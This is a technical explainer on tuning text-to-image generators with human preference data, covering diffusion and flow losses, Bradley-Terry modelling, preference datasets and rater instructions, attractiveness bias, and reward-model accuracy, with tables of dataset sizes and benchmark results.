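# Fine-tuning image generators on human preferences: reward models and direct preference optimisation

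## How image generators are trained and what a preference label is

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The trained generator can draw almost anything, but its pictures can have faults such as the wrong number of objects, blurry textures or extra fingers. Many developers therefore add a later stage of training, called fine-tuning, in which people mark the generated pictures they prefer and the generator is trained to produce more pictures like them.

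There are two main ways to fine-tune an image generator on human preferences. One trains a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and then tunes the generator until its pictures score well. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the generator on the compared pictures themselves, without a reward model. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 was tuned with DPO, and *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator tuned against reward models. Both methods use the same type of generator and the same type of label, and in theory they share an objective.

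### From noise to image

The generators in question make pictures by removing noise. To train one, developers spoil real images with known amounts of noise and have the network work out what was added. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later diffusion models follow. It makes a noisy image $x_t$ from a clean one in a single step:

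$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is an array of the same size, made of random draws from a standard normal distribution. The timestep $t$ runs from 1 to $T$ (Ho and colleagues used 1,000), and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. The image is nearly intact at $t=1$ and no longer visible at $t=T$.

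The network, $\epsilon_\theta$, takes in the noisy image, the timestep and the prompt $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. The subscript $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training adjusts them to make this loss small:

$$L_{\text{noise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training images with their captions, timesteps and draws of noise. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared errors over every value in the array.

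Subtracting the network's noise estimate from a noisy image and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image. This estimate is poor when the image is very noisy, so generation happens in small steps. The sampler starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. The original version also adds some fresh noise at each step. Most systems do all this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the compressed image is 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384 numbers.

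Flow models, which many newer generators use, replace the noise schedule with a straight line between image and noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Someone travelling along that line from image to noise has the constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it:

$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\|^2$$

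Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps to an image at $t=0$. (Some papers reverse the direction of time, which flips the sign of the velocity.) During training, many lines joining different images to different draws of noise pass through the same point at the same time, so no single velocity is right for all of them. A squared-error loss therefore trains the network to predict the mean velocity at each point and time (Chen, 2026, *How Generative Models Generate*). Under suitable conditions, following this mean velocity transforms the noise distribution into the distribution of real images.

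### Why the probability of an image is expensive

For each prompt $c$, a generator defines a probability distribution over images $x_0$, written $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$. Fine-tuning on preferences would be much easier if researchers could look up the probability of any given image and check whether training had raised it.

With a language model one can. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and attaches a probability to each, so the probability of the full text is a product of numbers already in hand. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) draws exactly this contrast: the ratio between a tuned and an original model is easy to compute for language models and intractable for diffusion models. The trouble is that a sampler can reach the same finished picture along endlessly many noisy paths, and the probability of the picture is the total over all of them:

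$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

Each path is a simple chain of small Gaussian steps, but the integral over all paths, in thousands of dimensions, has no usable formula. Ho and colleagues therefore optimised a bound on this probability, and the noise loss above is that bound without its weights.

There is a way around the integral. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) showed that every diffusion model has a deterministic counterpart, in which the starting noise fixes the whole path. Flow models work like this from the outset. With one path per picture, the exact probability follows from the velocity along it:

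$$\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(x_1) + \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\; dt$$

In this formula, $x_1$ is the noise that results from running the picture backwards through the model, and $p_{\text{noise}}$ is the normal density. The divergence, $\operatorname{div} v_\theta$, measures how fast neighbouring points move apart. The formula includes it because density falls where points spread out.

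The formula is exact but slow to compute. According to Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, one accurate value usually takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network. That count excludes the divergence, which takes a separate backward pass for each of the image's dimensions to calculate exactly. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher*, found that a single evaluation of the equivalent quantity for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about half an hour. Random estimates are quicker but grow noisier as images get larger. Ai and colleagues trained a network that gives likelihoods in a handful of steps, but they demonstrated it only on images of 64 × 64 pixels and smaller. A fine-tuning run would need these values and their gradients repeatedly for thousands of images, so practical methods all use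 a substitute for the true probability.

### Good examples and stronger prompts

A straightforward way to improve a generator's images is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training it with the same loss on a smaller set of images that people have picked for quality. *FAIL* (2026), a paper on a competing way to imitate good images, acknowledges that such curated sets raise quality but adds that they often miss the finer details of what people prefer.

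If two pictures of a pianist differed only in that one showed a sixth finger on one hand, nearly anyone would immediately prefer the other. A curated training set would contain at most the good picture, which the loss would treat as one more image to reproduce. Because the bad picture never appears in training, no part of the update pushes the generator away from it. An extra finger would also add little to the loss, which sums squared differences over the whole image. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary diffusion training as pure imitation, limited by its data.

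The 2020 results of Ho and colleagues show that the training objective is only loosely related to how good the pictures look. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, they trained one model on the proper likelihood bound and another on the simplified noise loss. The first had slightly better likelihood (at most 3.70 bits per value against 3.75, where lower is better) but produced much worse pictures, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and again lower is better. If likelihood is such an unreliable guide to quality on tiny images, there is little reason to expect that more of the same training will teach a model which of two good posters a person would prefer.

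Developers also have a tool that works while the picture is being made. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly blanked out the condition for some training examples (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in today's generators). The same network then learns to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step they ran it both ways and combined the answers:

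$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The second term on the right is the prediction without a prompt. With $w=0$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. This makes pictures cleaner and closer to the prompt, but also more alike. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the effect on a toy problem with points on a plane, where guidance removed the stray points but crowded the rest into the middle of the distribution.

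Classifier-free guidance is now standard and has made image generators far more usable. It amplifies the associations that the network already has with a prompt, both good and bad, but adds no information about human preferences.

Guidance also complicates fine-tuning, because developers must decide whether to train the guided prediction or the plain one. Xu and colleagues compared three settings while tuning Qwen-Image-2.0 against reward models. When they used guidance both to make the training pictures and to compute the updates, training became unstable and the images eventually collapsed. Without guidance, the model gradually lost styles and world knowledge. They chose to use guidance only to make the pictures.

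### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair supplies the comparison that imitation lacks. It consists of a prompt $c$, two images made for that prompt, and a label recording which of them someone preferred. By convention, $x^w$ is the winner and $x^l$ the loser. The label doesn't record the strength of the preference, so a strong preference and a near tie look the same in the data. Pairs are the most common form of preference data, according to Liu and colleagues, but some developers collect pointwise scores, which are absolute ratings of single images, and others ask for a ranking of several images.

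To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. Nearly all the methods borrow theirs from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each image has a hidden score $r(c,x)$ for its prompt, and that the chance of preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

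The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one picture of a lighthouse has a score of 3 and another has a score of 2. The gap is 1, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%, that a person prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The model predicts that if a hundred people compared the two lighthouse images, about 27 would pick the lower-scoring one. A dataset with one label per pair may well contain one of those 27 answers. A single label is therefore weak evidence, and the hidden scores can be estimated only from many comparisons.

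The scores also have no fixed zero. Lighthouse images scored 103 and 102 would produce the same choices as ones scored 3 and 2, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO for language models, showed that this is harmless, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best generator to train towards. The model also predicts that if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, people will choose A over C 88% of the time, but real choices are not always so consistent.

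### One objective, two routes

Even if the hidden scores were known, training a generator only to maximise them would be a bad goal, because it could end up producing only one high-scoring picture per prompt. In practice the scores are estimates, so training could also lead the generator to produce strange images for which the estimates are wrong.

Both approaches therefore start from a compromise. Call the generator under training the policy, $p_\theta$, and keep a frozen copy of it from before fine-tuning, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. The aim is then to maximise

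$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the images the policy generates. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$ over the same images. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to images that the reference model would rarely generate.

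The best policy depends strongly on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. Suppose a generator can make only two pictures, starts out making them equally often, and their scores differ by 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy makes the higher-scoring picture 73% of the time. With $\beta=10$ it does so 52% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ almost always. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety. For images, the penalty is hard to calculate because it contains $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, which takes a long time to compute.

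Developers also have to choose which images to train on. Offline training uses a fixed set of images and labels collected beforehand, often from older or different generators. Online training uses images that the generator being trained has just made, so the feedback addresses its current faults, but new images must be sampled and judged at every stage. Asking people to judge them each time would be slow and expensive, so a large part of a reward model's appeal is that it can score millions of new images. DPO in its original form is offline, but developers can also collect new pairs during training.

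The two approaches optimise the same objective in different ways. The first trains a reward network so that its scores, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. It then optimises the generator against those scores, either by reinforcement learning or by sending the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps. The second trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward network. This is possible because the objective has a known best solution, and rearranging it expresses the hidden score in terms of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

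## What human raters are asked and what their choices record

Both approaches learn from recorded choices, so the hidden score they aim for depends on who chose and what question they were answering. Four large collections differ in both. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) logged the choices of people making pictures for themselves in a web app. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) built ImageRewardDB with annotators from a professional labelling company. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) trained its own team of contractors to produce the HPDv2 dataset. The largest collection comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare pictures from competing generators and their votes decide a public ranking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used about 5 million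 of these votes, cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026.

| Collection | Who judges | Instruction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app, on their own prompts | Click the image you personally prefer, or declare a tie | 851,293 pairs (version 2) |
| ImageRewardDB | Annotators from a labelling company | Rank 4 to 9 images by alignment, fidelity and harmlessness | 136,892 pairs |
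| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | Rank images, considering aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality | 798,090 choices |
| Arena votes | Visitors to a ranking website, on their own prompts | Pick the image you prefer from two unnamed generators | About 5 million pairs |

The size given for Pick-a-Pic's second version comes from *FestDPO* (2026). The instructions for Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 are given as reported in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), which compares the wording used in several datasets and then describes an experiment on that wording.

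### People choosing for themselves

A Pick-a-Pic user types a prompt, sees two images and clicks the better one. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. Because the winner stays for the next round, someone who plays ten rounds may have compared one or two favourites with a series of new images rather than judged ten unrelated pairs.

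Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, required a Gmail or Discord login, and banned people who judged unreasonably fast. The first version's training set holds 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Wu, Hao and colleagues calculated that 4.7% of the distinct prompts occur more than 50 times each, and that these prompts account for 34.9% of the examples. The data also include anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can study one person's choices separately, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for the 631 most active users.

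*Human Preference Score* (2023) used an even earlier dataset, in which users chose pictures without instructions or set criteria. Its roughly 25,000 choices came from 2,659 users of a Discord channel, who asked a bot for several pictures and sent back the one they liked.

In all these cases the judge also wrote the prompt, and so knows things about the intended picture that the prompt leaves out. To see how much this matters, Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. These predictions scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (which exceeds 50% because the scoring gives credit for ties). People who see only the prompt and the two pictures seem not to be very good at guessing which picture the prompt's writer wanted.

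Arena visitors also write their own prompts, and their votes cover more than 100 generators, while Pick-a-Pic covers four basic models at various settings. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and poor prompts before using the data. They say the votes reflect general visual appeal and composition but are a weak guide to details that seldom decide a vote, such as whether the picture contains every requested object.

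Two studies offer some evidence of what people reward when they choose freely. Kirstain and colleagues had people rank images from nine combinations of model and guidance strength, and the higher-ranked combinations tended to have worse FID. The researchers suspect that strong guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people like, but less similar to ordinary photographs, which FID penalises. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, compared the human choices in Pick-a-Pic with those of Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that reads images and text. People gave more weight to photographic realism than the model did, sometimes even when the picture missed part of the requested style.

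*Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) replaced human raters with GPT-4 Vision, which made 1.2 million choices, more than any of the three human datasets from 2023 contains. But if a model weighs realism and style differently from people, its labels will repeat that difference, and collecting more of them won't correct it.

### Contractors following criteria

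Contractors have no picture in mind, so they need instructions on what to look for. Xu, Liu and colleagues wrote a document with three criteria. Alignment means the image matches the prompt. Fidelity means things have their proper form, so a unicorn has one horn and Spider-Man has two legs. Harmlessness means the image is not, for example, violent, pornographic, prejudiced or disturbing.

The document has rules for when these criteria conflict. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh alignment, unless one image matches the text clearly better and is only slightly worse in the other respects.

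Suppose the prompt asks for two unicorns by a lake. One picture shows two unicorns, but one has a second horn. The other picture shows a single unicorn, drawn perfectly. An annotator who follows the document should normally rank the picture of the single unicorn first. A Pick-a-Pic user who wanted two unicorns might well choose the other picture. Both choices would enter the data in the same form, as a prompt with a winning picture and a losing one.

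The annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for alignment, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for particular faults. The most common fault was a malformed body, at about 21% on average across types of prompt. The annotators then ranked the images by dragging them into five slots from best to worst.

HPDv2 has a looser instruction, which mixes personal taste with quality and prompt-following. Most of its prompts came from a public collection of real user prompts in which 28.5% contained the word "artstation", the name of an art website, and some asked for incompatible styles. Wu, Hao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as clear sentences and generated the images from the rewritten versions, so the contractors judged the images against text that users had not written.

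Most of HPDv2 consists of rankings. Each of 107,515 groups of four images was ranked by one contractor, and every ranking yields six comparisons, or 645,090 in total. (The paper's abstract gives 433,760 as the number of image pairs, but the group sizes add up to exactly that many single images.) The six comparisons cannot contradict one another, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Someone judging each pair separately could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rankings can therefore make people look more consistent, and closer to the Bradley-Terry model, than they would be if they made separate choices.

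The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties. If raters can't declare a tie, they have to pick arbitrarily when they have no preference, and their choice is recorded as a real one. Kirstain and colleagues tried three layouts in a pilot (four images without ties, two without ties, and two with ties) and found that the last gave the best engagement and the best agreement between raters. They kept the ties in their data and counted each as half a vote for each image. ImageRewardDB had raters place images in five slots that held at most two each, so nine images force four ties and leave at most 32 usable comparisons out of 36.

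### Marking faults instead of picking winners

A comparison doesn't show whether either image is good. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, argue that a model therefore learns very little from some pairs. The loser may be fine too if both images are excellent, and the winner is a bad example to follow if both are poor.

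For Z-Image, a generator with about 6 billion parameters, raters provided a different type of label for prompt-following. Each prompt was split into its elements: the main subjects, their attributes, actions and locations, and the style. Raters clicked on each element that the image failed to satisfy, and the score was the fraction of elements left unclicked. For "a red bicycle leaning against a blue wall, watercolour", the elements might be the bicycle, its colour, the wall, its colour, the leaning and the watercolour style. If the bicycle is green and everything else is right, the image scores 5 out of 6.

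A pointwise score rates each image on its own, so a 5 out of 6 means the same thing whatever the other images look like. The rater's clicks also record which part went wrong. The rater has much less room to favour an attractive image despite its mistakes.

The drawback is that the score covers only what the prompt mentions. A large dog in front of the bicycle would not lower it, since there is no element to click, and neither would an ugly composition. By counting elements equally, the developers also decide how important each one is, instead of leaving that to the rater. They treated aesthetic quality and how obviously artificial a picture looks as separate dimensions.

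### How often raters agree

Some disagreement is to be expected even if everyone has the same taste. Suppose two people share the same hidden scores and each picks the better image of a pair with probability $p$. If they choose independently, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The scores of the two lighthouse pictures in the previous section differed by 1, so $p$ was 73%. Two people would choose the same picture only about 61% of the time.

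Raters often disagree about which image is better. On 778 pairs, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time on average, and two researchers 71.2%. In HPDv2's test set, where ten people judged every group, agreement depended heavily on which generators had made the images. It was 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0, two versions of the same model, but 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker generator. This roughly fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more agreement when the difference in quality is larger.

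How often raters agree depends partly on which images are paired. Agreement will be high in a dataset that mostly pairs images from generators of very different quality, even if its raters are no better than others. Fine-tuning often needs comparisons between two images from the same good generator, and lower agreement rates are more realistic for those pairs.

Hiring affects agreement too. Xu, Liu and colleagues rejected candidates who scored low on a test of agreement with the researchers. Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 61% of their candidates, including some who disagreed with the checkers but could explain their choices. Their 57 raters had no special training in art, and 37 of them were between 25 and 35. Neither agreement rate shows whether raters disagreed because of carelessness or different tastes.

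### Attractive faces and the wording of the question

Raters can also agree for the wrong reason. Mannering and colleagues tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good image. They recruited 51 people online and kept 47, after excluding those who withdrew consent or didn't finish the survey. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four supposedly AI-made faces, but half the faces were real photographs of celebrities. One group ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

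The researchers looked only at how people ordered the real photographs hidden in each set. A generated face may lose because of a badly drawn eye, but two real photographs should be about equally realistic. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both in the fidelity group (p = 0.0018) and in the aesthetic group (p = 0.0006). More trustworthy faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

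The effect of attractiveness was larger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028), so asking about quality reduced the bias but did not remove it. Neither a reward model nor DPO can recover judgements that raters were not asked to make, so two developers who used the same images and training method could still get different generators if one asked about quality and the other about taste.

The evidence for the wording effect is weaker than the evidence for the bias. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so a high rank may have influenced the rating. It seems reasonable to assume that the real photographs were equally good, because none were labelled as blurry in the source dataset.

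The researchers simulated a public ranking from the participants' choices to see how such a bias could affect it. They matched less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1) against more attractive generated ones (67.9). After 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on another scale, and this lead corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller (63.5 against 53.7). The researchers chose these match-ups to expose a weakness, so the 124 points are not an estimate of the error in Arena's actual ranking.

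#### From labels to scores

The same study then examined five reward models trained on human choices. The researchers edited 100 celebrity photographs to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "wearing a hat" or "attractive", which produced 16,000 images. They scored each image with the neutral caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the score followed the strength of the edit.

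Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of four of the five models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic), 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward, it had the fourth strongest correlation, at 0.30, which vanished when the researchers used detailed captions. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetics predictor, two scorers not trained on human preferences.

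Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageRewardDB's instructions, which put the least emphasis on personal taste, may explain the difference. They add that rating each image before ranking may have made the annotators slower and more attentive. But ImageReward also has different prompts and a different underlying network from PickScore and HPSv2, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. The editor may also have changed more than attractiveness. Unedited photographs avoid that problem, and HPSv3's scores for them still correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness in two separate datasets.

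#### From scores to pictures

A biased score matters more once a generator is trained to raise it. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator against PickScore. In both cases, the faces became more attractive over three rounds of training, according to a separate network the researchers had trained to predict attractiveness. The faces also became younger and more feminine.

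The clearest result came from ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise the image's reward model score. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α initially produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of raising the HPSv2.1 score, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but here raising its score produced attractive faces instead.

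The researchers also tried to repair the scores. Given a reward score $S$ and a predicted attractiveness $A$, they computed an adjusted score

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

and chose the two constants to minimise

$$\|S-\hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second, the mutual information, measures how much attractiveness alone reveals about the score, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For each of five generators, the constants were fitted on 1,000 images and tested on 9,000 others. The original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, and after the adjustment none was above 0.11.

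This takes few resources and seems to work, but it relies on a second network's estimate of attractiveness, including any biases in it. It also fixes only faults that someone has already found. The researchers tested the adjusted scores, but not pictures from a generator tuned on them. Standard DPO has no reward model score to adjust, so a developer who uses it would have to correct or reweight the labels, or ask the raters a better question in the first place.

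## Training a reward model on human judgements

A reward model takes a prompt and an image and outputs a number estimating how much people would like that image for that prompt. Errors in this estimate can affect what the generator later learns to produce.

### From a pair of images to a loss

Most recent reward models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained to take in images and text together and write text in reply. The network cuts the image into patches, turns each patch and each piece of the prompt into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers that combine information between them. For the Arena reward model, Ban and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, and added a special marker to the end of the input. A single added layer, called a head, converts the network's final list of numbers at that marker into the score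 $r_\phi(c,x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the network and the head.

For each preference pair, the same network scores the winner and the loser separately. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choice:

$$L_{\text{pair}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c,x^w,x^l}\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x^w)-r_\phi(c,x^l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores the winner 0.2 and the loser 0.5. The formula then gives the recorded choice a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. Training adjusts the weights to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's, with a strength of 0.57, the probability the network had given to the other choice. If the winner were already ahead by 3, the strength would be only 0.05. The pairs the network gets wrong therefore have the most influence, including pairs where the rater clicked carelessly.

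A large network can memorise such labels. Ban and colleagues trained on their votes for only one pass. They also slightly altered each image's brightness, contrast and colour and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on these low-level properties.

### From small encoders to large vision-language models

The reward models of 2023 were much smaller. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. The score is the similarity between the two networks' outputs, so information from the prompt and image is combined only at the end. ImageReward uses BLIP, whose text layers can use the image features before the head produces a score. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the model overfitted quickly, and got better results by freezing some of its layers.

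In 65.1% of image pairs from prompts kept out of training, ImageReward gave the higher score to the image that annotators preferred. This percentage, called held-out accuracy, was 54.8% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

An accuracy of 65% is close to the rate at which two of the annotators agreed with each other, 65.3%. If those two shared the same hidden scores and chose independently, even a perfect reward model would match one annotator's choices only 65% to 78% of the time. It would be 65% if some pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, and 78% if all pairs were equally hard. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman at predicting users' choices, but they compared it with outsiders guessing what the prompt's writer wanted.

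Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on about 1.5 million pairs. They also changed the loss. Their network outputs a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each image, and the predicted choice is an average over the scores that these allow:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal N(r_1;\mu_1,s_1)\,\mathcal N(r_2;\mu_2,s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

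Here $\mathcal N$ is the normal density. If two means are 2 apart and both spreads are zero, the formula gives the usual 88%. If both spreads are 2, it gives about 73%. The network can therefore predict larger spreads for a hard pair, which reduces the loss from an unexpected label.

The larger network mattered much more than the new loss. Under the same training conditions, CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy on the test set of HPDv3, the dataset Ma and colleagues collected, and the 7-billion-parameter network reached 76.3% with an ordinary ranking loss. The new loss raised that to 76.9%, and on Pick-a-Pic it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8%. But a smaller vision-language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, did worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets.

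| Reward model | Underlying network | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 66.0% | 70.5% | not reported | 86.7% |

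The first four rows come from Ma and colleagues and the last from *HPSv3++* (2026). Among the three older models, PickScore is the most accurate on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 is the most accurate on HPDv2, so part of each model's accuracy comes from training on one group of raters' judgements of images from one range of generators.

Fine-tuning requires comparisons between images from a single generator, but many older datasets pair images from different ones. HPSv3++ therefore uses 212,000 new pairs of images, all made with one recent generator, Qwen-Image, and judged separately for prompt-following and aesthetic quality. The reward model also estimates how capable the generator is, and takes as input a number indicating how far the tuning has progressed.

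This second input is there because a fixed reward model can become less discriminating as the generator changes. During tuning, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for images made from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82. For HPSv3++ it rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The paper presents this rise as better discrimination, but it is weak evidence that the model can distinguish good images from bad ones, because one term in the model's training loss directly rewards a larger spread.

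In a more convincing test, the team tuned Qwen-Image once with each reward model, using the same settings, and asked 12 annotators to compare the results on 100 prompts. The annotators preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. However, HPSv3++ had already learned from Qwen-Image's pictures, because Qwen-Image produced the images in the new preference pairs. In automatic tests, HPSv3++'s advantage over HPSv3 was clearer on two other generators, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL.

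### Scoring by the probability of "yes"

A vision-language model writes text by giving every possible next token a probability, and an added head makes no use of this. The alternative is to ask the model a question about the picture and take the probability that its answer begins with "yes":

$$r_\phi(c,x) = P_\phi(\text{"yes"} \mid x,\ \text{"Is this a good image of: } c\text{?"})$$

The model doesn't have to write anything, because the probability that its first token is "yes" can serve as the score. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, trained one 2-billion-parameter model this way and another with a head. The "yes" version kept more of the original model's ability to understand images but was about two percentage points less accurate at predicting human choices, probably because they put the probabilities straight into the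 Bradley-Terry loss. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the model could not predict any choice with more than 73% confidence, however obvious it was.

The largest test of the idea is ByteDance's *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), in which the reward model judges whether one picture is better than another for the same prompt. During tuning, one of the two is a reference picture that the reward model has picked as the best of several candidates. The team trained versions of the reward model with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to tune two generators, ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 and the public FLUX.1-dev. The alignment scores below, out of 100, come from people who checked whether the pictures showed the key elements of 240 prompts.

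| Reward model size | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | Seedream 3.0 alignment | FLUX.1-dev alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

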